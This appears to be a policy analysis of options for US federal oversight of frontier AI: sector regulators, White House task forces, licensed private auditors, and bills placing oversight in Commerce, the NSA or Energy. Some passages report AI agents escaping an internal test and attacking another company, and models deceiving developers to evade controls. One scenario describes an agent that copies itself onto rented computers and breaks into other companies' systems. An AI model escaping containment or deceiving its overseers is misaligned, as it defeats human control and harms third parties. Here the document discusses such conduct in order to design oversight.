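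Agencies can already borrow staff from universities and non-profits, and the Pentagon can hire a limited number of experts outside the normal rules and pay scales. Mahmood proposes letting other agencies each hire up to 20 AI experts this way. House Republicans have proposed a smaller step, a pilot programme to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

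Fellowships avoid some of these problems because an outside organisation finds the candidates and often pays them. In June 2026 Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced technical and policy people into federal offices quickly.

Critics worry about who funds the fellows. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows in Congress and federal agencies through Horizon. The foundation also funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, and critics said the fellows would steer officials towards those risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. This could happen without anyone instructing the fellows, because a programme can choose people who already share its concerns, and fellows who hope to work in the same field afterwards have a reason not to offend its main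 funder.

Defenders of fellowships reply that the office hosting a fellow supervises the work and makes the decisions. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and an office that can't afford an expert might otherwise rely on lobbyists. These are good reasons to keep fellowships, but supervision is a weak safeguard when the office took on a fellow because nobody else there understood the subject. It would help to bring in fellows from programmes with different funders and to disclose who pays them, while a government salary would remove the need for an outside funder.

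### Experts whom nobody can check

Permanent staff can create a similar dependence, because a secretary who can't interpret a test result may have to trust her own testers much as she once trusted the company. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that governments need experts to manage complicated technologies, but that their expertise makes government decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said of a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

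She is still better off, because her testers do not profit from the model's sale and she can ask a second team to repeat their work. Caputo hopes that AI itself could help by translating technical records and exposing the assumptions behind a decision. That might work for an air pollution rule, but it is less reassuring when officials are deciding whether AI models are reliable.

The government would still need technical experts even if private bodies checked the companies that build frontier models. Ball (2025) proposes such a system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, with the government authorising and overseeing the private bodies. He points out that only a few companies build frontier models, so the law can keep track of them without a massive increase in the state's capacity. The small number does make the job more manageable, although Ball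 also notes that the companies update their models almost weekly. But he wants developers to give the government models to test for national security risks before release, and officials would have to be able to tell a competent private inspector from a lenient one.

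## The case for existing agencies, White House coordination and private auditors

A government with good technical staff still has to decide who acts on what they find. Some people want the regulators of medicine, finance and aviation to apply their existing powers to AI. Others want the White House to coordinate the departments, and still others want private auditors to do most of the checking. None of these approaches requires a single federal regulator. Sector regulators and the White House could also start without a new law, which Congress cannot agree on.

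### Regulators that know their sectors

Bank examiners already know how banks fail and aviation inspectors know why aircraft crash, while an agency that dealt only with AI would have to learn both. Sector regulators also have inspectors, lawyers and statutes that courts have already interpreted. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices under laws that Congress wrote for devices in general.

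The widest survey of such powers is *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, published in 2024 by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. It quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, as saying "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." It makes more than 80 recommendations for the White House, the Labor and Education Departments, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies.

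Banking and workplace safety show how existing legal powers can apply to AI. Suppose a bank pays an AI company to decide which transactions to block. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the bank's federal regulator examine that work much as if the bank did it itself. Examiners could ask the AI company how it protects the service from intruders and what happens when the model fails. Congress gave the credit union regulator a similar power in 1998 because of worries about the millennium bug, but let it lapse at the end of 2001.

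The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. If a warehouse operator let an AI system drive its forklifts and ignored repeated near misses, inspectors could cite the operator without waiting for a rule on AI. The maximum fine for a serious violation was about $16,500 in 2025, which would matter more to a small warehouse operator than to a frontier developer.

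Neither power would have let an inspector into OpenAI's test in July, because the test didn't involve services to a bank or put workers in danger. The Center's survey is mainly about protecting consumers, workers and families, so it is more useful on unfair lending than on loss of control. It also does not assess whether its recommendations would survive a legal challenge. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which makes it riskier to stretch an old law to cover a new technology. The Center itself thinks Congress will need to legislate.

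Ball has another objection to policing only the uses of AI. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, law enforcement would have 10,000 cases to pursue, and the developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next one. Regulators could instead require every business to assess its AI systems before using them, but that would create paperwork across the whole economy, and one fix by the developer might do more good at less cost.

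### How agencies carried out earlier AI orders

Relying on existing agencies also assumes that they will act when the White House asks them to. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) tested this assumption on two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided the three documents into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that agencies had carried out each one.

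As of November 2022, fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements could be verified as met. For 26 of them, it was unclear whether agencies had complied, so agencies may have done some of this work out of public view. But agencies had met none of the act's four requirements with deadlines, all of which had passed. One of these required the federal personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists.

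The 2019 order is the most relevant here because it required agencies to do roughly what the Center for American Progress later did for them. Each agency with regulatory powers had to publish a plan listing the laws it could use to regulate AI, the information it collected from companies, and any action it was considering. The plans were due in May 2021. Eighteen months later, only 5 of 41 agencies had published one. The departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, were among the agencies that had not.

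The five plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes, more than 32 collections of information and four planned actions, while the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section.

Nobody had said clearly which agencies had to file a plan. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee and got no answer, so the figure of 41 is their own estimate. The White House budget office issued its instructions about 16 months late, two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election, so agencies had to finish their plans under a president who had not asked for them. This may excuse some agencies, but it also shows that work under an executive order can easily stall when the president changes.

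The 2020 order called for something simpler, a public list of each agency's own uses of AI. Twenty-one of 37 large departments and agencies had published no list. The housing department's list reported no uses, although an earlier study had found some there.

An agency that ignores a request for a plan may still enforce its own statutes well. The study is better evidence about how agencies respond to instructions sent to dozens of them at once than about how a bank examiner would handle a faulty model. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that future orders name the agencies they cover and define what counts as AI. They also recommend more funding for expertise and more leadership from senior agency and White House officials.

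### AI czars and the Super Intelligence Force

A "czar" is a presidential aide who coordinates policy on one subject across departments. The title is informal and carries no legal powers. Events in June 2026 illustrate the case for having one. CISA was supposed to spread powerful models for cyber defence, but the Commerce Department's order took one away. Someone close to the president could have noticed the conflict and made the two departments settle it beforehand.

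David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the AI czar for the first part of Trump's second term. He advised the president and helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025. He was a special government employee, a status for people expected to work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year. El Cronista reports that he left the post when his term ran out. This status lets a president bring in someone from industry quickly, but it is poorly suited to a job that may take years.

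Jay Clayton succeeded Sacks as czar and also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

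The Force's main strength is probably that its leaders are powerful, but they have less technical experience. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* shows that all four have law degrees. Clayton also studied engineering and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. None has worked as an AI researcher, so they will depend on others to interpret test results.

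The reported charter covers AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity. It also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would directly address the information gap, though only Congress could impose it on the whole industry.

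The Force must report to Trump after 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The report is due on February 12, 2027, if the 120 days began on October 15, when *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported the adoption of the charter, or on February 1 if they began with Trump's announcement on October 4.

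The Force also has to promote AI. Trump told it to keep America ahead in the technology and to protect Americans' interests, and it must handle the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers. One group can reasonably weigh benefits against risks, but this one reports to Trump, who would not welcome a finding that a leading model is dangerous. He has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

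Democrats have objected that a task force cannot replace legally binding safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would lead to real protections or only good publicity.

### What a coordinator can order

Congress usually gives a power to a particular official or commission. The commerce secretary can restrict exports, for instance, and the FTC can sue a company for deceiving customers. A White House coordinator has neither power, but can ask an official who has one to use it. If the official refuses, the coordinator can ask the president to order the official to act or to appoint a replacement.

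| Step | Can the Super Intelligence Force order it? | Who else could? |
|---|---|---|
| Call departments to a meeting and ask for their plans | Yes, while the president supports it | The president |
| End a dispute between two departments | It can recommend a solution | The president, within the limits of their statutes |
| Make an AI company answer written questions | No | The FTC; a congressional committee, by subpoena |
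| Stop foreigners from using a model | No | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Delay a model's release to Americans because it is dangerous | No | No agency has a clear general power |
| Pay for more testers | No | Congress, through an appropriation |

In practice, a White House request can be enough to change what an agency does. Administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, and it stopped. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, the president has also been able to dismiss an FTC commissioner who resists. Ferguson could ask his commission to demand information from AI developers, as it did in 2025 with companies that make companion chatbots. The legal authority for that demand would come from the FTC's statute, not the Force's charter, so a court would consider whether the statute allowed it.

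A coordinator is of least use against an authority gap, because the members of the Force cannot pool powers that none of them has.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department's task force is closer to enforcement because its members can investigate and prosecute. The department announced it on November 5, three weeks after the memorandum that created it. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general lead it, and its members come from offices including the FBI and the National Security Division.

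It coordinates the department's AI cases and takes over the work of an earlier task force. It must also keep offices from interfering with each other's work, recommend priorities and act as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It writes guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures.

The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. It apparently cannot veto a case. The National Law Review expects these notices to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. But a central office might connect incidents that look unrelated. Hugging Face, for example, reported its break-in to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

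The earlier task force had a different purpose, which was to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The memorandum behind it, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), said AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The same office now coordinates both prosecutions for misusing AI and lawsuits against state rules that may be meant to prevent misuse. Someone who thinks criminal law is enough would see no contradiction between these roles, but prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and a developer that loses control of a model by accident may have committed no crime.

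### The September accord

Private checks could start earlier, while a company is still building a model. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, including an outside audit and a review by the company's board. El Cronista adds that the accord calls for risk assessments and for internal checks on what models can do and how they behave.

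Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. This view has some merit. Developers know their models better than anyone else, and a board can stop a release overnight without proving anything in court. The accord also produced a concrete commitment within ten weeks, when the companies promised in December to hire outside auditors.

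Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force, and nothing released in early October gave the Super Intelligence Force a role in enforcing it. The FTC could perhaps still sue a company for deception if the company advertised an independent audit that never took place. A company that quietly stopped its audits and made no claims about them would face less risk of such a suit.

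### Ball's licensed auditors

Ball's proposal of 2025 gives private auditors a legal role. It relies on tort law, under which people who suffer an injury or a loss can sue whoever wrongfully caused it. Developers would accept audits in return for protection from some of these lawsuits. The scheme has seven parts:

1. A legislature creates a government commission that licenses private bodies to set standards for AI developers. Each body must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the industry.
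2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies. The body publishes safety and security standards, audits the developer once a year and certifies it if it meets them.
3. A certified developer gets protection from tort lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.
5. A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
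6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can withdraw the licence of a private body that is negligent, for example one that ignores violations.

Ball's protection covers a developer only when other people misuse its certified model. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the developer unless the developer's conduct had been bad enough to remove the protection. The hospital could still sue if the developer's own model escaped from a test and attacked it. For the same reason, the protection would not have covered OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face.

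Ball compares frontier models to telephones and electricity. People cannot sue a phone company because a swindler called them, and he thinks intelligence has even more uses that a supplier cannot control. Without some protection from lawsuits, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. This is a fair criticism of using lawsuits to set standards, but it is a weaker answer to the hospital's problem, since the hospital may have nobody else to sue if the criminal is abroad or has no money. Ball also offers weaker protections, such as covering only incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, or presuming that the developer took reasonable care, which the hospital could try to disprove.

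The scheme would cover more of a company than the June order does. Ball wants oversight of the whole firm, including models it keeps for internal use, because models now change too often to be a stable target. An auditor could therefore have looked at the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI. But OpenAI's models began the behaviour in May and attacked in July, so an annual audit could easily have missed both. Ball expects private bodies to develop automated monitoring, which might be quick enough if it worked.

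He prefers several private bodies to one government regulator partly because a central regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and the many others whose income AI threatens one place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, since it has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls.

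These problems are serious, but his own plan has them too. It needs a statute and a new commission, whose members would come from bodies such as CAISI or be appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would be smaller than a full regulator and have no general power to write rules, but Congress could still underfund it and interest groups could lobby over the appointments.

Developers can also decline to join. A company that does not expect to lose a lawsuit would give up little by staying out, and might be the one that most needs an audit.

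### An industry body and two California bills

The AI industry could have one body that disciplines its members, instead of several competing auditors. American finance has long worked this way. Most firms that buy and sell securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that examines and fines them. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has pointed to finance as a field where regulators and companies worked out risk models together.

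The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which developers share information about safety. Ball thinks a neutral go-between like this is useful because competitors who exchange such information directly may break antitrust law. The Forum cannot fine anyone, though. Unless a law made membership compulsory, a company could leave an industry regulator as soon as it faced a penalty. There are also so few frontier developers that each would be judging its direct rivals. They might go easy on one another, or agree on standards that a newcomer could not afford to meet.

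Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to private checks on AI. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, closely resembled Ball's plan. The state attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, supported the bill.

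AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public have a way to report misconduct by auditors. This modest step would at least create a record of who had audited whom and what complaints followed.

Ball designed his scheme so that a state could adopt it and private bodies could work across state lines. He would still prefer a federal law, because a developer protected in California could face a lawsuit in Texas. The Justice Department might also challenge a state scheme.

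### Auditors who compete for clients

If developers choose their auditors, auditors have a reason to please them. A strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one and eventually relax its standards or close. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. AI auditors would be worse off in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers, so losing one client could ruin a small firm.

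Ball's main safeguard is the threat that the commission will withdraw a private body's licence. Every developer the body has certified would then lose its protection at once. If two companies use the same lenient auditor and one causes a disaster, the other could also lose its protection, even if it did nothing wrong. Both therefore have a reason to avoid an auditor with a poor reputation.

This might work well against a small auditor, but using it against one that had certified most of the industry would expose many innocent companies to lawsuits, so the commission would probably hesitate. Developers could then feel safest with the largest auditor, however lenient it was. Ball accepts that the power is blunt and expects the commission to save it for serious misconduct. A commission that could also fine an auditor, or suspend it from taking new clients, could act in less extreme cases.

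He suggests other rules to keep auditors independent. The law could require them to sell their shares in AI companies, bar people who had recently worked for a frontier developer from their boards, and limit the proportion of their staff who came from the industry. Each rule would shrink auditors' supply of people who know how frontier models work, much as the rules on shares do for government testers.

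None of them changes who pays the auditors. The commission could collect a fee from all developers and assign an auditor to each, so that auditors would not lose contracts for reporting bad news. Ball would probably object that this removes the competition that is supposed to keep audits cheap and inventive. Letting auditors compete for the commission's approval instead of the developers' might preserve some of that competition. The companies that signed the September accord are choosing their own auditors, and no commission exists to license those auditors.

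## The case for one existing department

Even if private auditors inspect the developers, somebody in government has to license the auditors, read their findings and decide when to stop a model. Some lawmakers want to give that work to one existing department. Nobody in government was responsible for monitoring the internal test that OpenAI's agents escaped in July. If one department were responsible, a company would know whom to call about a dangerous model, and Congress would know whom to question afterwards.

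An existing department also has lawyers, secure offices and a Senate-confirmed secretary, so it could probably start before a new agency had hired its first staff. But it would probably pay most attention to the AI risks closest to its usual work. Commerce promotes American companies, the NSA spies on foreign governments, and the Energy Department maintains nuclear weapons.

### The 2024 Senate framework

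In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) published a plan for overseeing the most advanced models. They left open who should run it. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an archived copy of the plan, gives four options:

- A new interagency body, modelled on the committee in which several departments jointly review foreign investments in American companies.
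- The Commerce Department, using its standards institute and the bureau that runs export controls.
- The Energy Department, because of its powerful computers, national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
- A new agency, because the risks do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The NSA was not on the list.

The overseer would have had the same powers wherever it was placed. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big customers and check who they were. Developers would notify the overseer before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations in total, and would need a licence before releasing it. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. Even if a single department were in charge, it would have borrowed weapons specialists from other agencies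 to work alongside AI engineers.

The licence would have depended only on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this limit in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI asked the senators to include systems that are hard to control, since these could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them mean well. The Hugging Face attack strengthens that objection, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

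By December 2024 the four senators had chosen the Commerce Department. They and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, according to her office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. That Congress ended within weeks without passing the bill.

### Commerce and the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for Commerce is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The under secretary would write the rules, receive reports from developers, and license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess developers much as Ball's auditors would.

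A developer's duties would grow with its size. The comparison below follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which measures revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Type of developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; tell Commerce about critical safety incidents |
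| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pass an annual audit of compliance with it, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time |

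A critical safety incident could be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control. It could also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a designed test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has grown.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model could contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The last case covers loss of control, which the 2024 framework left out.

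If the danger were imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and he could renew the final order only by making a new finding. He would have to give his reasons and set conditions for lifting the order. The company could demand a quick hearing, where he would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A company that violated the order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation.

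Anthropic had few of these protections when Commerce restricted its models in June. The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce would be a single owner in a very strict sense. If the NSA thought a model was about to cause a disaster and the commerce secretary disagreed, the NSA could not restrict it on those grounds. It would have to persuade him or get the president to overrule him. This arrangement would give companies certainty but make the country depend heavily on one official's judgement.

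In support of the bill, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's test environment and that such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked the bill because it would cover only a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone.

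Supporters also like that Commerce would do little of the technical work itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the department would set standards for verifiers and intervene only in an emergency, while specialists from industry examined the models. That suits a department short of testers, though its staff would still have to understand the verifiers' reports.

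Fathom (2026), the non-profit that backed California's similar bill, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, instead of only when a catastrophe is imminent. This limit seems a serious flaw in the July text. A verifier might find that a company's test environments leak, well before anyone could show that a disaster was near.

### What happens to state laws

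The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors named frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what they had in mind. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for what the states themselves buy. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law.

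Trahan praised the bill in July for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". On November 19 she released an outline of an updated version, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the update would set only a minimum standard, so stronger state protections would stand. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

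The change matters to the case for a single owner because it would let states require stricter audits if Commerce did the job badly, which the July version would not have allowed. But a developer might again face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which state laws were "more protective".

### Doubts about Commerce

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for saying little about the office that would carry it out. The bill creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions. It authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts, yet most of the bill's rules would be due within 180 days. The secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, unlike the department's other under secretaries.

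An earlier draft, proposed by Trahan and Obernolte in June, would have given CAISI a firm legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

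This weakens the argument that an existing department can start sooner. Commerce would have a building and a payroll, but the under secretary would have to find staff for a new office during the 180 days. Congress could save time by building on CAISI. The House Science Committee (2026) takes roughly that approach in its bill, which gives Commerce 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have been revising its text since July, and adding the missing funding and hiring powers would be among the easier fixes.

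Commerce's conflict of interest would be harder to fix. The department helps American companies sell their products abroad, so its secretary would likely be reluctant to suspend one of the country's most valuable exports. CAISI's recent troubles also suggest that being in Commerce does not make testers independent of the White House. But moving the job to another department would not solve that problem, because every department head answers to the president.

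### The NSA

The NSA knows more than any civilian department about how states break into computers. Its staff can compare a model's behavior with classified information about real attacks and see whether a foreign government is already using a similar method. The agency's director also designates covered frontier models under the present system.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the NSA the power to review covered AI models. Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and other bodies. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA the model, information about its training and safety tests, and its release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical,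 biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30.

The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The rule protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

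Secrecy is the most common worry about the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that criticises the classified tests in the June order on the grounds that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. It suggests having federally funded research centres assess the tests and Commerce's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would be useful even if the NSA kept the lead, since it could explain how it chooses partners without disclosing dangerous information, such as how to attack a power station.

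An intelligence agency may also have different goals than a safety regulator. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to Americans, but it is also valuable to the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks. The agency might sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret rather than have it repaired, a choice a civilian tester would not have to make.

ControlAI recommends against putting the government's AI safety institute in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal rules on "US persons" would make it hard to work with American AI companies. These rules limit what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, including American firms. Congress could remove this difficulty by writing an exception for model testing, but many members would hesitate to give the NSA new access to American companies' records.

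OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to CAISI, the civilian tester, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for transparency, public accountability and independent oversight of frontier AI. A civilian department could meet those conditions more easily than a spy agency. The argument is sound, but OpenAI also has an interest in which agency is chosen, since CAISI's tests are voluntary and the NSA's reviews under the Gottheimer bill would be mandatory.

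### The Energy Department

The case for the Department of Energy is very strong when it comes to nuclear weapons. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, and the department controls access to it. A tester without that access could ask a model for help with a bomb but might not recognise a correct answer. Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear security agency on this problem. In 2025 the company reported that a filter they had developed together correctly classified 96 percent of conversations in early tests as worrying or harmless.

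Several of the department's laboratories also work on defences against biological weapons. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, so most of their scientists are not on the federal pay scale that makes it hard for CAISI to recruit.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose the Department of Energy in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in a testing programme at the department and provide information on request. A company that did not take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control as well as weapons, and the department would have to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight.

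The bill requires a company to take part in testing but does not require its model to pass. It would close much of the information gap and leave part of the authority gap to a later law. That may be sensible if nobody yet knows what a passing score should be, but it is less reassuring if the laboratory's report is alarming and the company wants to go ahead anyway.

Energy has little experience regulating software companies, and it reported no powers over AI under Trump's 2019 order. It also uses AI in its own national security work, so it would be judging products from companies whose help it wants. The June draft by Trahan and Obernolte gave Energy a supporting role instead, in a programme for testing AI systems that it would run with the standards institute and the National Science Foundation.

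Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also discussed a bill, but it is not clear which department would do the testing. The comparison below covers the other designs.

| Design | Home | Who appoints the head | Access to models | Power to stop a release | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate framework, 2024 | Left open | Left open | Compulsory evaluation before release | Yes, by refusing a licence | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats |
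| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Commerce | The commerce secretary | Licensed verifiers have continuous access to very large developers' records | Yes, for 45 or 90 days, if catastrophe is imminent | Weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised AI, loss of control |
| American AI Security Act, 2026 | Commerce for rules, NSA for reviews | The president, with the Senate's consent | Compulsory before release | Generally yes, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats |
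| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy | The president, with the Senate's consent | Compulsory | Only if the developer refuses to take part | Weapons, loss of control and other harms |

### A model that helps someone grow a virus

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI development spending trains a model above the 10^26 threshold. The model is poor at hacking, but it can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus and explain why a batch failed. The company thinks its safeguards will block such requests and plans to release the model next month.

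In principle, the 2024 framework would handle this well. The company would need a licence, and the overseer could refuse one or limit the model to vetted laboratories. That decision would depend on whether the evaluators could get around the safeguards and recognise good advice about viruses. The Department of Energy's laboratories would be more likely to manage this than most offices. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, though, a laboratory could discover the danger and still be unable to stop the release if the company had cooperated.

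Under the Gottheimer bill, the NSA could insist on changes, but it would need to borrow biologists quickly. If they took three months to test the model in a laboratory, the deadline would pass before they finished.

The FRONTIER Act is weakest here, because this company is too small to need a verifier. Commerce would see the company's published plan and an audit of whether the company had followed it. Commerce would also receive the company's own reports of catastrophic risk, but this company believes it has none. If Commerce learned of the danger in some other way, the secretary could suspend the release within days. The under secretary could not issue a rule to put similar companies under closer watch, since the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

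### An agent that escapes an internal test

Suppose one of the largest developers is testing an agent meant only for its own researchers. The agent gets out of the test, copies itself to rented computers and starts breaking into other companies' systems, and the developer doesn't notice for three weeks.

A licence for release would not have helped, because the company never planned to release the model. Under the 2024 framework, the government would have known that the company was training the model, but little more. The Gottheimer bill would not have required a review either. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Energy's testers might have examined the model and warned that it tended to evade controls, but the bill's main sanction is a ban on release.

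The FRONTIER Act does much better. Under it, a verifier could have read the test records during those three weeks, and the company would have had to report the loss of control once it knew. The secretary could have suspended the model's internal use if he had judged that a catastrophe was imminent. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wants to add rules on containing models. Such rules might prevent an escape, while the rest of the bill mostly deals with what happens after one.

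But an order to the developer would not remove the copies from the rented computers. The FBI would have to trace them, CISA would have to warn likely victims, and the NSA might know whether a foreign government had obtained one. A single department in charge could make sure someone called the other agencies in the first hour, but it could not do their work.

Energy and the NSA know the most about weapons, while Commerce would have the strongest powers over a model that never goes on sale. Congress could give Commerce the decision and require it to get test results from the other two. Congress would also need to require the secretary to respond to the results in writing, since CAISI's findings apparently had little effect on Commerce's order in June.

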